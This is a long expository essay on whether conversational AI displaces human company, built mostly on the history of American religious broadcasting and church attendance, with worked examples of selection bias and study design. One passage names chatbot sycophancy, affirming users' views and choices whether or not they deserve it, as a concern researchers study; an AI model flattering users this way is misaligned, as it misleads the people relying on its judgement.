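# Does conversational AI displace human community, and what past media can tell us

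## Displacement, selection and how to tell them apart

Conversational AI is software that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. People mostly use it for practical tasks, but many also talk to it about quarrels or grief, or when they are bored. Someone who talks to a chatbot about a bad week may afterwards see friends less, as much as before, or more. Researchers have asked similar questions about other media for about seventy years, including whether religious radio and television kept people away from church, whether the home internet kept them away from each other, and how online worship services, live or recorded, affected in-person attendance. In 2025 and 2026 they studied chatbots too, using randomised trials and surveys repeated with the same users a year later.

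A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is made for friendship, romance or emotional support. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, does many kinds of task, and people also ask it for personal advice. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a US survey in which roughly three-quarters of teenagers had used a companion. Personal conversation is a small share of the very large number of messages people send to assistants. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection.

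### Less contact, the same, or more

*Displacement* happens when using a medium reduces a person's contact with other people or participation in a group. *Substitution* is displacement in which the person drops a human activity because the medium meets the same need. A widower who watches a televised service on Sunday morning and no longer goes to church has substituted the broadcast for the congregation. If he watches in the evening and still goes to church in the morning, the broadcast is a *supplement*, because his amount of human contact stays the same. If the televised preacher persuades him to join a Bible class, the result is *complementarity*, where use increases contact.

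The distinction between increasing, decreasing and supplementing human contact is old. Wellman, Quan-Haase and colleagues (2001) used it in the title of *Does the Internet Increase, Decrease, or Supplement Social Capital?*, and concluded that online talk supplemented face-to-face and telephone contact. Authors do not always distinguish "supplement" from "complement". *Digital Companionship* (2025), which draws on interviews with people who use AI companions and assistants, describes AI relationships as "enduring supplements" in one sentence and as bonds that "complement rather than replace" human ones in another. The second phrase does not imply that the users saw more people.

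The choice of measure also matters. Hours of company, the number of people someone meets in a week, attendance at services and the feeling of loneliness can change in different directions. Stein et al., in *Feeling Better…But Also Less Lonely?*, suggest that a television show might help viewers feel connected on one lonely evening without changing their lasting loneliness. A chatbot user could feel less lonely and, for that reason, see fewer people, which would still be displacement.

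### Time taken, or need already met

A medium can displace time with other people simply by using up hours, as when someone spends an evening with a chatbot instead of going to choir practice. But the hours may come from television or sleep, without reducing anyone's time with others. Zhao and colleagues point out that an AI assistant may even free up time to spend with other people by speeding up work.

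In the other route, the medium meets the need that would have led the person to go out. Peter Horsfield described this for American religious television in *Religious Television and the Local Church*. His key term is "satisficing", meaning that people with a need tend to stop looking once they find something easy and good enough, even if something better is available. A viewer who starts asking religious questions because of a programme may take the programme itself as the answer and never try a church.

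Practical needs work in the same way. According to Zhao and colleagues, an assistant can displace contact directly, by replacing the person the user would have asked, or incidentally, by taking over a task that used to involve others. Suppose a man spends a minute asking a chatbot how long to roast a shoulder of lamb. Otherwise, he would have called his sister and talked for forty minutes, mostly about other things. Hours of use are therefore a fair guide to displacement by time but not to displacement by need, since even a light user can lose a good deal of company.

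This may also happen more slowly, as people lose their taste for human company. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions, raises the possibility that an always available and accommodating partner makes the compromises of human relationships feel less worthwhile. If so, the chatbot's manner matters as well as its availability. Researchers look in particular at *sycophancy*, in which the chatbot affirms the user's views and choices whether or not they deserve it, and *relationship-seeking behaviour*, in which it acts like a friend by showing feelings, sharing things about itself and expressing investment in the user.

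How far a medium can meet a need depends on what the human activity supplied, and a congregation supplies several things at once. Television conveys the sermon and the music well, but company less well. Members also give each other practical help, such as a lift to hospital or meals after a birth. They have duties, such as setting out the chairs and teaching the children, and they notice when a regular is missing. A television preacher can do none of this for a particular viewer. A chatbot can hold a conversation, which is something like company, and can advise on how to get to the hospital, but it can't drive the user there, doesn't give them duties to other people, and won't send a neighbour to check on them if they fall silent.

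People also join churches through these ties. Horsfield reports that when the magazine *Church Growth: America* surveyed over 4,000 people, between 75% and 90% said friends or relatives had brought them into their church. A study that counted only hours of company would miss someone who still had company but no longer had the duties that went with it.

### Bonds with people on a screen

Viewers grow attached to figures on a screen, which makes substitution easier to believe. Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl named this attachment in the journal *Psychiatry* in 1956, using "para-social relationship" for the "seeming face-to-face relationship between spectator and performer", as quoted in Reagle's *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*. The host speaks directly to the audience and adjusts the performance to viewers' probable replies. AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction* gives the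 example of a viewer who talks back to a nightly news anchor, misses the anchor on vacation days and may grieve when the anchor retires.

Horton and Wohl called the intimacy an illusion because it runs one way. Hippel (2003), in *Parasoziale Interaktion*, a German review of the idea and its later history, says the viewer's freedom to leave at any moment and lesser responsibility for the relationship differ only in degree from ordinary relationships. The bond differs in kind because it lacks any real give and take. Viewers can choose among the relationships on offer, but they cannot change one or start a new one, and the performer has to guess how they react.

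Hippel also corrects a common reading of the 1956 article. Horton and Wohl saw parasocial ties as normal and thought they usually supplemented social ones, replacing them only in extreme cases. Later researchers, most influentially Rosengren and Windahl in 1972, recast the parasocial tie as a "functional alternative" that satisfies the same need as company, which nearly makes substitution part of the definition. Hippel objects that viewers also get things from a performer that they cannot get from friends, such as the chance to try out a role without committing to it. The objection seems sound, so a strong bond with a newsreader or a chatbot is, on its own, weak evidence that anyone has dropped a friend.

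Chatbots fit the old concept of a *parasocial relationship* awkwardly, since a chatbot receives what the user writes and responds to it. The term now means a bond that someone feels with a broadcast figure or a machine that does not return it as a person would. The University of Cambridge's *Why people form parasocial relationships* (2025) reports that the Cambridge Dictionary made "parasocial" its word of the year for 2025, with a definition that includes bonds with an artificial intelligence.

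### How selection misleads

The simplest way to look for displacement is to compare users with non-users, but this can mislead because the two groups differ before use begins. This is called *selection*, and it means that a gap between the groups need not be an effect of use. Two invented towns show how selection can make the comparison badly wrong in either direction.

The first town has 1,000 adults. Without religious television, 500 devout people would each attend 40 services a year and the other 500 would each attend 4. When the programmes arrive, 80% of the devout and 20% of the others watch them, and watching cuts each viewer's attendance by 10%.

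| Group | People | Services a year, each |
|---|---|---|
| Devout, watch | 400 | 36 |
| Devout, do not watch | 100 | 40 |
| Others, watch | 100 | 3.6 |
| Others, do not watch | 400 | 4 |

The viewers average (400 × 36 + 100 × 3.6) / 500 = 29.5 services a year, and the non-viewers average (100 × 40 + 400 × 4) / 500 = 11.2. Every viewer attends less than he or she would without the programmes, and the churches have lost 1,640 attendances a year out of 22,000. Selection hides this displacement, because frequent churchgoers were more likely to watch in the first place. Anyone who saw only the two averages would conclude that religious television goes with churchgoing, and might credit the programmes for it.

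Real audiences resemble this one. Horsfield found that most viewers of American religious television were already active church members, and that the more strongly religious a programme was, the fewer outsiders watched it. The Annenberg–Gallup study of religious broadcasting had to account for this pattern.

In the second town, 200 lonely people have 5 hours of company a week and 800 others have 15. Half of the lonely people take up a companion chatbot, and a tenth of the others do. Suppose the chatbot encourages its users to ring people up, and each gains an hour of company a week. Now 100 users have 6 hours and 80 have 16, an average of 10.4. Among the non-users, 100 have 5 hours and 720 have 15, an average of 13.8. Users have over three hours less company than non-users because lonely people were more likely to take up the chatbot. A newspaper could mistake this selection for displacement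 and report that chatbots isolate people, even though this one isolated nobody.

Researchers can correct for this by comparing viewers with similar non-viewers. Among the devout, viewers attend 36 services and non-viewers 40, and that difference of four is the true effect. But the method works only for traits that the researcher thought of and measured well. A survey question about how religious someone is measures devoutness only roughly, and any remaining differences in devoutness still distort the comparison.

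### What each kind of study can show

Interviews are useful for learning how displacement might happen. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said her conversations with an AI companion made her feel less like talking to her boyfriend. Nearly all the Replika users in *Digital Companionship* said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed. Both reports may be accurate, but they don't show how common either experience is, and nobody can tell from memory how many friends they would have seen without the app.

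A one-time survey questions many people on a single occasion. It is cheap, and with a proper sample it gives a good picture of who uses what. But it cannot separate an effect from selection, however many people answer. Wellman and colleagues surveyed 39,211 people in 1998 and found that heavy internet users took part more in voluntary organisations and politics. The internet may have drawn them in, or people who were already active may have had more reason to go online. The respondents had also all chosen to visit the National Geographic Society's website, so they were not a random sample.

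In a *panel study*, researchers question the same people two or more times to follow how each person changes. In the churchgoing town, a panel study would show the future viewers' average falling by a tenth, from 32.8 services before the programmes arrived to 29.5 afterwards, while the non-viewers' average stayed at 11.2.

A panel study is less reliable when something else in a person's life changes both their chatbot use and the time they spend with other people. A man whose wife dies between two interviews may lose most of his social life and install a companion chatbot in the same month. The panel will record that he started using a chatbot and saw people less, even though the chatbot didn't cause the loss. More frequent interviews help to establish which change came first.

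Panels also miss whatever happened before they began. Of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues enrolled, 49.5% had been on the platform for more than a year, so any human company they had already lost was part of their starting point. People also drop out of panels. In this one, 1,182 people answered the first survey and 439 answered the second. Statistical corrections for drop-out rest on assumptions about the people who left. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so for the link between chatbot use and human company, their panel is a one-time survey, and a lack of company could have led people to use the chatbot.

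In a *natural experiment*, circumstances outside the users' control decide who gets the technology. A television signal may reach one valley years before the next, or an outage may cut off one region. Viewers did not choose their valley for its reception, so selection is much less likely to explain differences between the valleys, and researchers can observe ordinary life over years. But the places may differ in other ways. The valley that got the signal first may also have had a better road, and with only two or three places to compare, a factory closing in one of them can outweigh the technology's effect. There are few natural experiments for products that reach a whole country on the same day.

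Researchers can also run a trial that introduces a technology, in which they recruit volunteers and randomly choose who gets the chatbot. With enough volunteers, both groups include about equal numbers of lonely people, devout people, and people with traits that nobody thought to ask about. A survey can't ensure this balance. But trials are somewhat artificial. They run for weeks, while habits and friendships change over years, and a volunteer who chats for five minutes a day because the instructions require it may have little in common with someone who chats for hours because he wants to. The result also depends on what the comparison group does instead. Zhao and colleagues add that such trials reveal effects only on new adopters, and that they will get harder to run as people who have never used AI become scarce.

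Researchers can instead run a *deactivation experiment*, in which randomly chosen users give up a technology for a set time and are compared with users who keep it. Economists had already done this with Facebook before Zhao and colleagues did it with ChatGPT. The method studies established users with settled habits, who should show displacement if there is any. But participants know what they have given up and can guess why, so they may phone their friends more than they otherwise would. They also have to agree to stop. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people who would do so for $40 a week, which excluded everyone who valued AI more than that. And if more people drop out of one group than the other, the two groups may no longer be comparable.

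A subtler difficulty with deactivation experiments is that taking an assistant away after two years does not recreate a life without it. Someone who suddenly loses an assistant may ask colleagues questions that a person who never had one would know how to look up, which would make the experiment overstate how much contact the assistant had displaced. The experiment could also understate displacement if friends drifted away during those two years, since two weeks without the assistant will not bring them back.

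### Reading the size of an effect

Studies measure company and loneliness on different scales, so researchers often report a *standardised effect*, which states the effect in standard deviations of the outcome. The standard deviation is a measure of how widely people differ. For a trial with two groups,

$$d = \frac{\text{mean with the technology} - \text{mean without it}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

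If the time people spend in company each week has a standard deviation of 8 hours, a loss of 48 minutes is an effect of −0.1 and a loss of 4 hours is an effect of −0.5. By a convention from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large, so an effect of 0.1 is very small. When the outcome follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 puts the average person in one group above 54% of the other group, and a gain of 0.5 above 69%.

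Many papers report beta instead of d, and what beta compares depends on the study. In a trial, it is usually the difference between the groups. In a survey, it is usually the difference in the outcome, in standard deviations, associated with one standard deviation more use. The same beta can therefore compare people who have an assistant with people who don't, or people who use one somewhat more with people who use it less.

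Detecting small effects takes large trials. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and nearly 1,600 for an effect of 0.1. A null result from a few hundred people therefore doesn't rule out a small effect. An average can also hide a large loss among a few people. A mean loss of 48 minutes a week could be 48 minutes for everybody, or eight hours for one person in ten and nothing for the rest. The second case would worry a pastor or a doctor much more.

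### The people who are no longer asked

All of these calculations concern the person who uses the medium, but the sister who never gets the call about the lamb loses company too. Zhang and colleagues raise this under the heading "From bowling alone to chatting alone", after the political scientist Robert Putnam's book *Bowling Alone*. They write that when users turn from family and friends towards an AI companion, the family and friends also lose interaction and support. Older technologies such as the telephone at least connected the user to another person.

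Studies of individuals may not only overlook the loss to chatbot users' friends but also use those friends as the comparison group. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of friends, one friend in each pair takes up a chatbot and the other does not. Everyone starts with 15 hours of company a week. Each user then spends two hours less a week with the friend, so users and non-users both drop to 13 hours. A researcher who compares the two groups finds no difference and reports no effect, though all 200 people have lost two hours a week. Randomisation does not fix this if the friends are in the comparison group. If they are outside the study, the researcher measures the users' loss correctly but misses the equal loss to their friends.

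Groups add a further complication because many need a minimum number of people. If a church choir shrinks from twelve singers to four because the others stay home to watch televised services, it may well disband, and the remaining four lose their weekly time together even though they never watched. To detect these losses, researchers have to compare whole towns, schools or congregations with and without the technology, and measure how much time everyone in them spends with other people.

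## Religious television and church attendance in the United States

American churches took up broadcasting almost as soon as it began. The Pittsburgh radio station KDKA broadcast the Sunday service of Calvary Episcopal Church on 2 January 1921, two months after the station first went on the air. Thirty years later, nearly every American radio station gave some time to religion, and television stations had started to do the same. Churches were spending a good deal on programmes without knowing who their audience was or whether those people still came to church on Sunday.

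Late in 1951 the National Council of Churches, an alliance that includes most of the large Protestant denominations, set up a project to study religion and the television and radio audience. Parker, Barry and Smythe (1955) describe the results in *The Television-Radio Audience and Religion*. They chose one city, New Haven, Connecticut, so that they could study the audience and the local churches together. A Yale sociologist had already drawn a sample of one in twenty of the population, which gave them 3,559 households.

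Three in five of these households regularly watched or heard at least one religious programme. Fulton Sheen, a Catholic bishop with a weekly television talk, reached 23.4% of all the households, more than the next six religious television programmes combined. Assuming two viewers per household, his New Haven audience was nearly twice the number of people who attended Sunday morning worship in all the area's Protestant and Orthodox churches.

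The audience for religious programs had not, on the whole, given up on church. Parker and colleagues compared the audience with the non-audience by education, occupation, type of household and many other characteristics, and found few sizable differences. Homes in which the wife did not attend church were more common in the non-audience.

Few of the city's Protestant ministers said that broadcasting kept people away from church. Of the 91 with views on broadcasting, 51 thought it had no effect on attendance at their churches. Another 26 thought it had some effect, but only eight of them said it reduced attendance. Most of the 91 had been on the radio themselves, which may have made them less concerned. When interviewers asked whether religious programmes reached people who did not go to church, 72 said yes, and 62 of those were thinking of people kept at home by age or illness.

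Parker and colleagues also recorded interviews of two to four hours with some families, and religious broadcasts seemed to encourage church involvement in some cases and replace it in others. A woman of 59, whom they call Mrs Clark, had taken enough comfort from the minister Norman Vincent Peale's broadcasts to go back to teaching Sunday school. Mrs Wakefield, a Presbyterian widow of 71, had handed her church duties to younger people and now listened to the radio sermons of another minister, Ralph Sockman. She could go out but preferred to stay home, and the researchers called Sockman's programme her "terminal substitute" for church. But she had already stepped back from her duties, so it is hard to say whether Sockman drew her away or just kept her company once she was leaving, a problem in every later study too.

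### The electronic church

The clergy became much more worried in the 1970s, when a new kind of broadcaster took over religious television. Hoover (1985), in *The 700 Club as Religion and as Television*, explains that the label "electronic church" referred to broadcasters who syndicated their programmes nationally and paid for the airtime by asking viewers for money. Most were evangelicals, Protestants who stress personal conversion and the authority of the Bible. The best known included Jerry Falwell of the *Old Time Gospel Hour*, Jim Bakker of the *PTL Club* and Pat Robertson, whose Christian Broadcasting Network (CBN) made *The 700 Club*.

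According to Horsfield, viewers gave $51.8 million to the *PTL Club* and $38.4 million to Falwell's programme in 1979. Meanwhile the mainline churches, the older and generally more liberal denominations such as the Methodists, Presbyterians and Episcopalians, were losing income and members. They were also losing airtime, because they could not outbid preachers who raised money on the air. Broadcasters had even begun to offer telephone counselling, which had been a pastor's job. A minister whose congregation was shrinking could easily link the decline to the success of religious television.

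A 1981 editorial in Christianity Today, an evangelical magazine, described the criticisms of the electronic church. Most were about its message, which critics thought was too easy and too shaped by what donors would pay for. The editors thought the most serious charge was that the preachers were taking money from the churches and, in one critic's words, "bodies out of church pews". They rejected this charge and suspected that many of the critics simply disliked evangelical religion and resented its success. Ben Armstrong, who ran the trade association National Religious Broadcasters, told them that liberal groups were apprehensive "because we seem to be succeeding".

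Neither side had much evidence. In *Research and Religious Television*, Horsfield found it curious that so much public concern came with a "virtual absence" of factual checking.

### The study that both sides paid for

In July 1980 the National Council of Churches and National Religious Broadcasters invited all sides in the dispute over religious television to fund a joint study. Fore (1984), who headed the Council's communication commission, describes the study from the mainline side in *Religion and Television*. Thirty-nine organisations raised $175,000. A Catholic chaired the project, the National Council coordinated it, and National Religious Broadcasters held the money. According to Christianity Today's *A Study Finds Little Evidence that Religious TV Hurts Local Churches* (1984), the largest donors were CBN, which gave $27,000, and the ministries of Falwell and Bakker, which gave $20,000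 each. Together, these three broadcasters supplied 38% of the budget.

The work had three parts. A team at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School of Communications, led by its dean, George Gerbner, analysed the programmes' content. The Gallup Organization surveyed the country, and the Annenberg team then ran a more detailed regional survey. They published the results in April 1984. Only 15 of the 101 programme titles in the content analysis came from local churches or mainline bodies, so the report's "religious television" is essentially the electronic church.

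Fewer people watched religious television than broadcasters and polls had suggested. Falwell had claimed 25 million viewers for his programme alone, and in a 1981 Gallup poll 32% of respondents, equivalent to some 71 million people, said they had watched a religious programme in the past week. The Annenberg team instead used viewing diaries that households kept for the ratings company Arbitron, and estimated that 13.3 million people, or 6.2% of the television audience, watched at least a quarter of an hour a week.

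Fore thought even this was too high. The team had counted the households that tuned in, according to the diaries, and multiplied by 2.4, the average number of people in an American household. But religious programmes aired at odd hours, and many of their viewers lived alone. Assuming 1.4 or 1.8 viewers per set, Fore estimated the audience at 7.2 or 9.2 million. The researchers agreed that their figure was "most certainly a high estimate".

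The viewers were older, poorer and less educated than non-viewers, and more of them lived in the rural South and Midwest. Evangelical belief predicted viewing better than age, income or churchgoing did. Of the viewers, 48% went to church weekly and 75% went at least monthly. When asked whether religious television had changed their involvement in their local church, 7% said their involvement had increased and 3% said it had decreased.

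The 3% figure became the headline, and it roughly limits how much religious television could have reduced churchgoing. If 3% of 13.3 million viewers cut back, that is about 400,000 people. If the audience was the 71 million who claimed to watch, it is about 2.1 million. Fore notes that two-thirds of viewers did not belong to mainline churches, which leaves between 130,000 and 700,000 mainline members who became less active. Cutting back is also less serious than leaving. The mainline churches had lost millions of members over two decades, so television preachers can hardly have been the main reason, unless viewers badly misreported their own behaviour.

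Viewers may have been fairly bad at judging whether religious programmes affected their church attendance. The gap between the poll and the diaries suggests that people overstated their viewing several times over, and their reports of churchgoing may be unreliable too. The question also asked them to estimate how often they would have attended without the programmes. A viewer whose attendance declined over five years might attribute the change to a new pastor or bad knees, even if television contributed.

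Other answers in the same survey are less reassuring. Some 14% of viewers called their viewing a "substitute for going to church", and about 20% said they watched on Sundays during church hours. Yet only 3% had become less involved. The most likely explanation is that many of the 14% had never attended church, or had stopped for some other reason, such as difficulty getting there, before they began watching.

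Gallup's analysts tried to account for selection by comparing people of similar religiosity. They found no sign that viewers in the sample as a whole attended less, volunteered less or gave less to their churches. But viewers were less involved than non-viewers in some small groups, including people who needed help to get around, people over fifty, divorced people, people with little schooling and people who had become dissatisfied with their church.

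Poor health or a quarrel with the pastor could explain much of this, since either might lead someone both to skip church and to watch services at home. The *Christianity Today* editorial quotes Robert Liebert, a psychologist who had studied the question for the National Council of Churches, as saying that dissatisfied people had left their denominations before they found the electronic church. The programmes may still have made people less likely to return. Someone who breaks a hip and gets used to watching services at home may continue to do so after she is well enough to attend church. Researchers who survey each person only once cannot distinguish her from someone who never recovered.

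### The other rival

The Annenberg team found that heavy viewers of religious programmes attended church more and gave more to it than light viewers did, while heavy viewers of general television attended and gave less. The team concluded that "the churches' principal competition is not the television ministry but general television". Gerbner told *Christianity Today* that it was "as if TV viewing supplanted the needs religion fulfilled before".

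Gerbner had been developing for years the idea that commercial television gives its heavy viewers a shared outlook on life, much as a religion does. If so, television could displace churchgoing by meeting the same need, even though people watched mostly in the evening, when few services were held.

The evidence that general television reduces church attendance is no better than the evidence that religious television increases it. In both cases, researchers found a correlation between viewing and attendance. Nearly everyone, including the critics, accepted that religious viewers attended more because they were already devout. By the same reasoning, heavy viewers of general television may have attended less because they were less devout, or because they were lonely or unwell and had more free evenings. The two audiences also overlapped a great deal. *Christianity Today* reports that religious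 viewers watched news, comedies, soap operas and game shows in almost the same proportions as everybody else.

The study's sponsors drew different conclusions from it. The broadcasters felt that it had cleared them, and Armstrong said the remaining challenge was to reach the many people who were not watching. Fore agreed that the electronic church did not seriously threaten the mainline as an institution, but he thought it threatened mainline theology and failed at evangelism, since it mostly addressed people who already believed.

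Some sociologists were unimpressed by the Annenberg project. *Star Wars of a Different Kind* (Hadden and Frankl, 1987), a critique of the project's politics, points out that people were calling it "the definitive" investigation before the research had begun. Their companion article, *A Critical Review of the Religion and Television Research Report*, argues that Gerbner's methods were inadequate for questions about viewers' lives and that the results added little to what earlier researchers had observed. The Annenberg researchers defended themselves two years later in *Responses to "Star Wars of a Different Kind"* (1989).

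Joint funding by opponents is a decent protection against slanted results, and it makes the 1984 findings more believable than anything either side had commissioned alone. It offers less protection against a weak design. The two sides disagreed about whether people who took up religious television then went to church less, but the study they funded collected data from only one point in time.

### Three explanations, tested on Protestants and Catholics

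A year later, Gaddy and Pritchard (1985) reached a less reassuring result in *When Watching Religious TV is Like Attending Church*. They used an older Gallup survey of 1,553 people, conducted in November 1978, to compare three explanations of how viewing and attendance might be connected.

In the persuasion model, religious programmes encourage people to go to church, so viewing raises attendance. In the informational needs model, churchgoing makes people want to know more about religion, so they watch religious television. Both models predict that people who watch more also attend more. In the functional similarity model, watching and attending serve much the same purpose, so someone who has had enough of one wants less of the other. This model predicts that, among otherwise similar people, those who watch more attend less.

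Gaddy and Pritchard used multiple regression to hold demographic and religious differences constant. Their results favoured functional similarity, the idea that religious television can serve some of the same purposes as attending church.

Gaddy and Pritchard then looked for cases where religious television should compete less with church attendance. A Protestant service centres on preaching, prayer and music, all of which television can carry. Catholics go to Mass above all for communion, which they cannot receive from a screen. If viewing competes with attendance because the two are similar, the effect should be much weaker among Catholics. Protestants who watched more did attend significantly less, while Catholics showed no such pattern. Religious radio, which Gaddy and Pritchard judged less like a church service than television is, had no relation to attendance. People who read the Bible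 more attended more.

These checks make it less likely that illness alone explains the result. If it did, we would expect the same pattern among Catholics, who also fall ill, and among radio listeners, since a bedridden person can listen to the radio. The checks aren't conclusive, because there were fewer Catholics than Protestants in the country, and presumably in the sample, which makes a real effect among Catholics harder to detect.

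Viewers appear to attend church more in 1984 and less in 1978 mostly because the two results compare different people. The 1984 headline compared viewers, who were a devout group, with everyone else. Gaddy and Pritchard in effect compared devout viewers with devout non-viewers. Both results can be true at once, as in the invented churchgoing town of the previous section.

The question remains partly open because Gallup's analysts also controlled for religiosity in 1984 and found no loss of attendance in the sample as a whole. They may have measured religiosity differently. They may also have missed a loss among Protestants by averaging them with Catholics, who had none.

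Gaddy and Pritchard's method may also have been unfair to the broadcasters. If a programme makes a lukewarm Baptist more devout and she starts going to church every week, comparing her only with equally devout people will miss the benefit, because the comparison holds constant the devoutness that the programme changed. A crude measure of devoutness could cause the opposite error by leaving some selection in the comparison, which would make the loss in attendance look smaller than it was.

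On balance, the 1978 data are the best evidence in this debate that religious television displaced some churchgoing. However, they come from a single survey, and the functional similarity model also allows for the reverse effect. For example, a Protestant who stops attending church for some other reason may start watching because she misses the sermon.

### What viewers said about themselves

The broadcasters' favourite evidence was a survey that CBN commissioned of its "partners", the people who sent it money regularly. CBN asked them whether its programmes had changed their involvement in a local church. Overall, 34% said they had become more involved and 2% less, according to the *Christianity Today* editorial. Horsfield gives the results separately for partners with and without a church. The table shows these results alongside the Annenberg–Gallup answers and two other surveys of the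 period.

| People questioned | More involved | Less involved |
|---|---|---|
| CBN partners with a church | 36% | 2% |
| CBN partners without a church | 19% | 9% |
| Viewers in the Annenberg–Gallup study | 7% | 3% |
| Religious audience, American Research Corporation poll (attendance only) | 26% | 9% |
| Members of Irvington Presbyterian Church | not given | 3% |

In every survey that asked about both gains and losses in church involvement, more people reported a gain. The size of the gain depended heavily on who was answering. CBN's partners, who helped pay for the programmes, were about five times as likely as ordinary viewers to report that they had become more involved. They were the most enthusiastic part of the audience, and because the network itself was asking whether its work did any good, partners who had drifted away from their churches might not have wanted to say so.

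Horsfield reads the second row as a sign that religious television is riskier for people with weak ties to a church. That may be right, but the survey sorted partners by whether they had a church when they were interviewed, after the programmes had already affected them. Someone who left a congregation because of CBN would be counted in the "without a church" row, and someone who joined one because of CBN would be counted in the row above. Even if the programmes affected everybody alike, this sorting would make them look better for people with a church and worse for people without one.

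The Irvington figure comes from Hilton, whose work Horsfield describes. Hilton asked the members of one Presbyterian congregation about televised worship services. Only 3% said the broadcasts had made them less involved in their church, but 9% said they had at some time stayed home to watch one when they could have gone. The question about staying home is better because it asks about something people can remember doing, but missing an occasional Sunday is a small loss.

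Both of Hilton's percentages are probably too low because he could only question people who were still members. Any survey of a congregation misses people who have left altogether, whether for television or for another reason.

### Whose money was it?

Estimates of religious broadcasters' annual income ranged from about half a billion dollars to over a billion. Religious television may have displaced donations to churches, just as it may have displaced attendance, but donations are easier to measure than involvement.

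In a Gallup poll that Horsfield cites, 26% of religious television viewers gave at least a tenth of their income to religion, compared with 11% of non-viewers. This doesn't show that churches got the money, because the question covered gifts to "your church or other religious organization", which included television ministries such as Jim Bakker's. The Annenberg–Gallup study measured gifts to churches and to religious programmes separately. People who gave to one tended to give to the other, and among people of similar religiosity, viewers did not give less to their churches. Only 6% of viewers contributed regularly to the programmes.

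CBN also surveyed former partners, people who had stopped giving regularly within the past year. They had sent it an average of $107 over that year, just under a fifth of their religious giving. 42% said most of their money went to their local church, and only 11% said CBN got the largest share. But one would expect people who had pulled back from CBN to favour their churches.

Hilton asked most directly whether religious television took money from churches. Of the Irvington members, 15% had given money to television worship services. Of those, 13% said the money would otherwise have gone to their church, and 87% said it would not. By their own account, about 2% of all the members had diverted some money from the church.

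A small panel that CBN assembled, with 18 partners and eight prospective ones, raises a doubt about such answers. Most of the panel tithed, setting aside a tenth of their income for religious purposes, and gave most of the tithe to their church before sending anything to CBN. They saw the two gifts as complementary, and Horsfield concludes that evangelicals' gifts to broadcasters came on top of what they gave their churches. But because a tithe is a fixed sum, a family that sets aside $2,000 and sends $300 of it to a broadcaster gives its church $1,700. Whether the church has lost $300 depends on whether the family would otherwise have given it that money, sent it to a missionary society, or kept it. A donor can therefore sincerely feel that she has put her church first and still be giving it less than she would have.

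### Leaving one church for another

Some critics feared that television would make religion private, a matter of belief and comfort at home without a congregation. Drawing mainly on the 1984 Gallup survey, the sociologist Robert Wuthnow found only qualified support for this idea in *The Social Significance of Religious Television* (1987). He proposed focusing instead on the divisions within American religion. Viewing largely followed existing divisions and reinforced them.

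This fits Horsfield's view that the main effect of religious television on church membership was probably to move people from one church to another. A Methodist who enjoys an evangelical programme may begin to find her own church dull by comparison. Her pastor and the television preacher also tell her different things, which is uncomfortable, and she can end the discomfort by joining a church that resembles the programme. Switching is much easier than starting to attend church for the first time, because she already has the habit of going.

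Armstrong, speaking for the broadcasters, said much the same. He told *Christianity Today* that people moved by the programmes "seem to have joined evangelical churches", where the preaching resembled what they had heard on the air, but nobody had counted them. A 1973 study by Bibby and Brinkerhoff, which Horsfield cites, offers indirect support. It found that only 9% of new members of conservative churches were converts from outside, so these churches clearly gained most of their members in other ways. But the study was not about television and cannot show how many viewers changed churches because of it.

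If such moves were common, they would explain why local clergy and national surveys disagreed. When the Methodist leaves, her pastor loses a member and may well blame the preacher she talks about. But she truthfully tells Gallup that religious television has made her more involved in her local church, and national attendance stays the same or rises slightly.

By the definitions used here, nothing has displaced her contact with other people, since she still spends Sunday morning in a full room. But the people there do not know her yet, and her friends at her old church see less of her, which none of these surveys measured.

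## What religious broadcasters did with the people who responded

The broadcasters could have checked Armstrong's belief that viewers went on to join evangelical churches, because so many viewers contacted them. Falwell's programme received about 10,000 letters each working day in 1978, and the *PTL Club* claimed more than 478,000 calls to its prayer lines in 1979. Broadcasters encouraged this with free gifts, partly to collect names for their mailing lists. Falwell's organisation bought two million "Jesus First" pins to give away in 1979. Horsfield gathered the available evidence on whether people who wrote or phoned after a programme joined a congregation.

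### The call centre in Boston

CBN kept unusually detailed records. From October 1977 its Boston television station also served as a counselling centre for New England. Viewers of *The 700 Club* could phone during the programme to talk or pray with a counsellor, who recorded what the call was about. Horsfield obtained the totals for two years.

| Recorded by the counsellors | 1977–78 | 1978–79 |
|---|---|---|
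| Calls | 15,253 | 20,972 |
| Prayer requests | 14,569 | 21,928 |
| Family problems | 1,338 | 2,317 |
| Emotional problems | 939 | 1,134 |
| Conversions | 1,246 | 1,478 |
| Referrals to clergy or a church | 601 | 517 |

Over the two years, the centre took 36,225 calls, and counsellors recorded 2,724 conversions and 1,118 referrals, or about three referrals per hundred calls. Referrals went to callers with every kind of problem, including callers who had asked for one. Even if every referral had gone to a new convert, 1,606 converts, or 59%, would not have received one. The referral rate fell from 3.9 per hundred calls in the first year to 2.5 in the second, even though counsellors recorded more conversions and many more family problems.

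Horsfield does not vouch for the accuracy of the counsellors' categories, and some counsellors may have recommended a church without writing it down. Many callers simply wanted someone to pray for them. A caller who already had a pastor may not have needed another.

Many callers probably already had a church. In 1978 CBN studied the partners who used its telephone counselling and found that 90% belonged to a church, 80% were women, 70% were over 35, and 84% had no college education. Horsfield concluded that the service mainly gave older churchwomen support and companionship, and he wondered whether it complemented or replaced the care they got from their churches. A woman who phoned CBN about her marriage might have stopped confiding in her pastor or a friend at church, even if she still attended every service.

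The 90% figure can't be applied directly to the Boston callers, because CBN surveyed only its regular donors and so missed anyone without a church who phoned once and never sent money. Hoover provides a partial check from the Annenberg team's regional survey, which included about 120 viewers of *The 700 Club* in the Northeast. Only about half of them gave money to religious programmes, but 68% went to church at least weekly and just 8% went once a year or less. Few viewers, then, were strangers to church. But the callers CBN counted as converts were probably less typical, and a referral would have mattered most to them.

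### What the viewer heard and received

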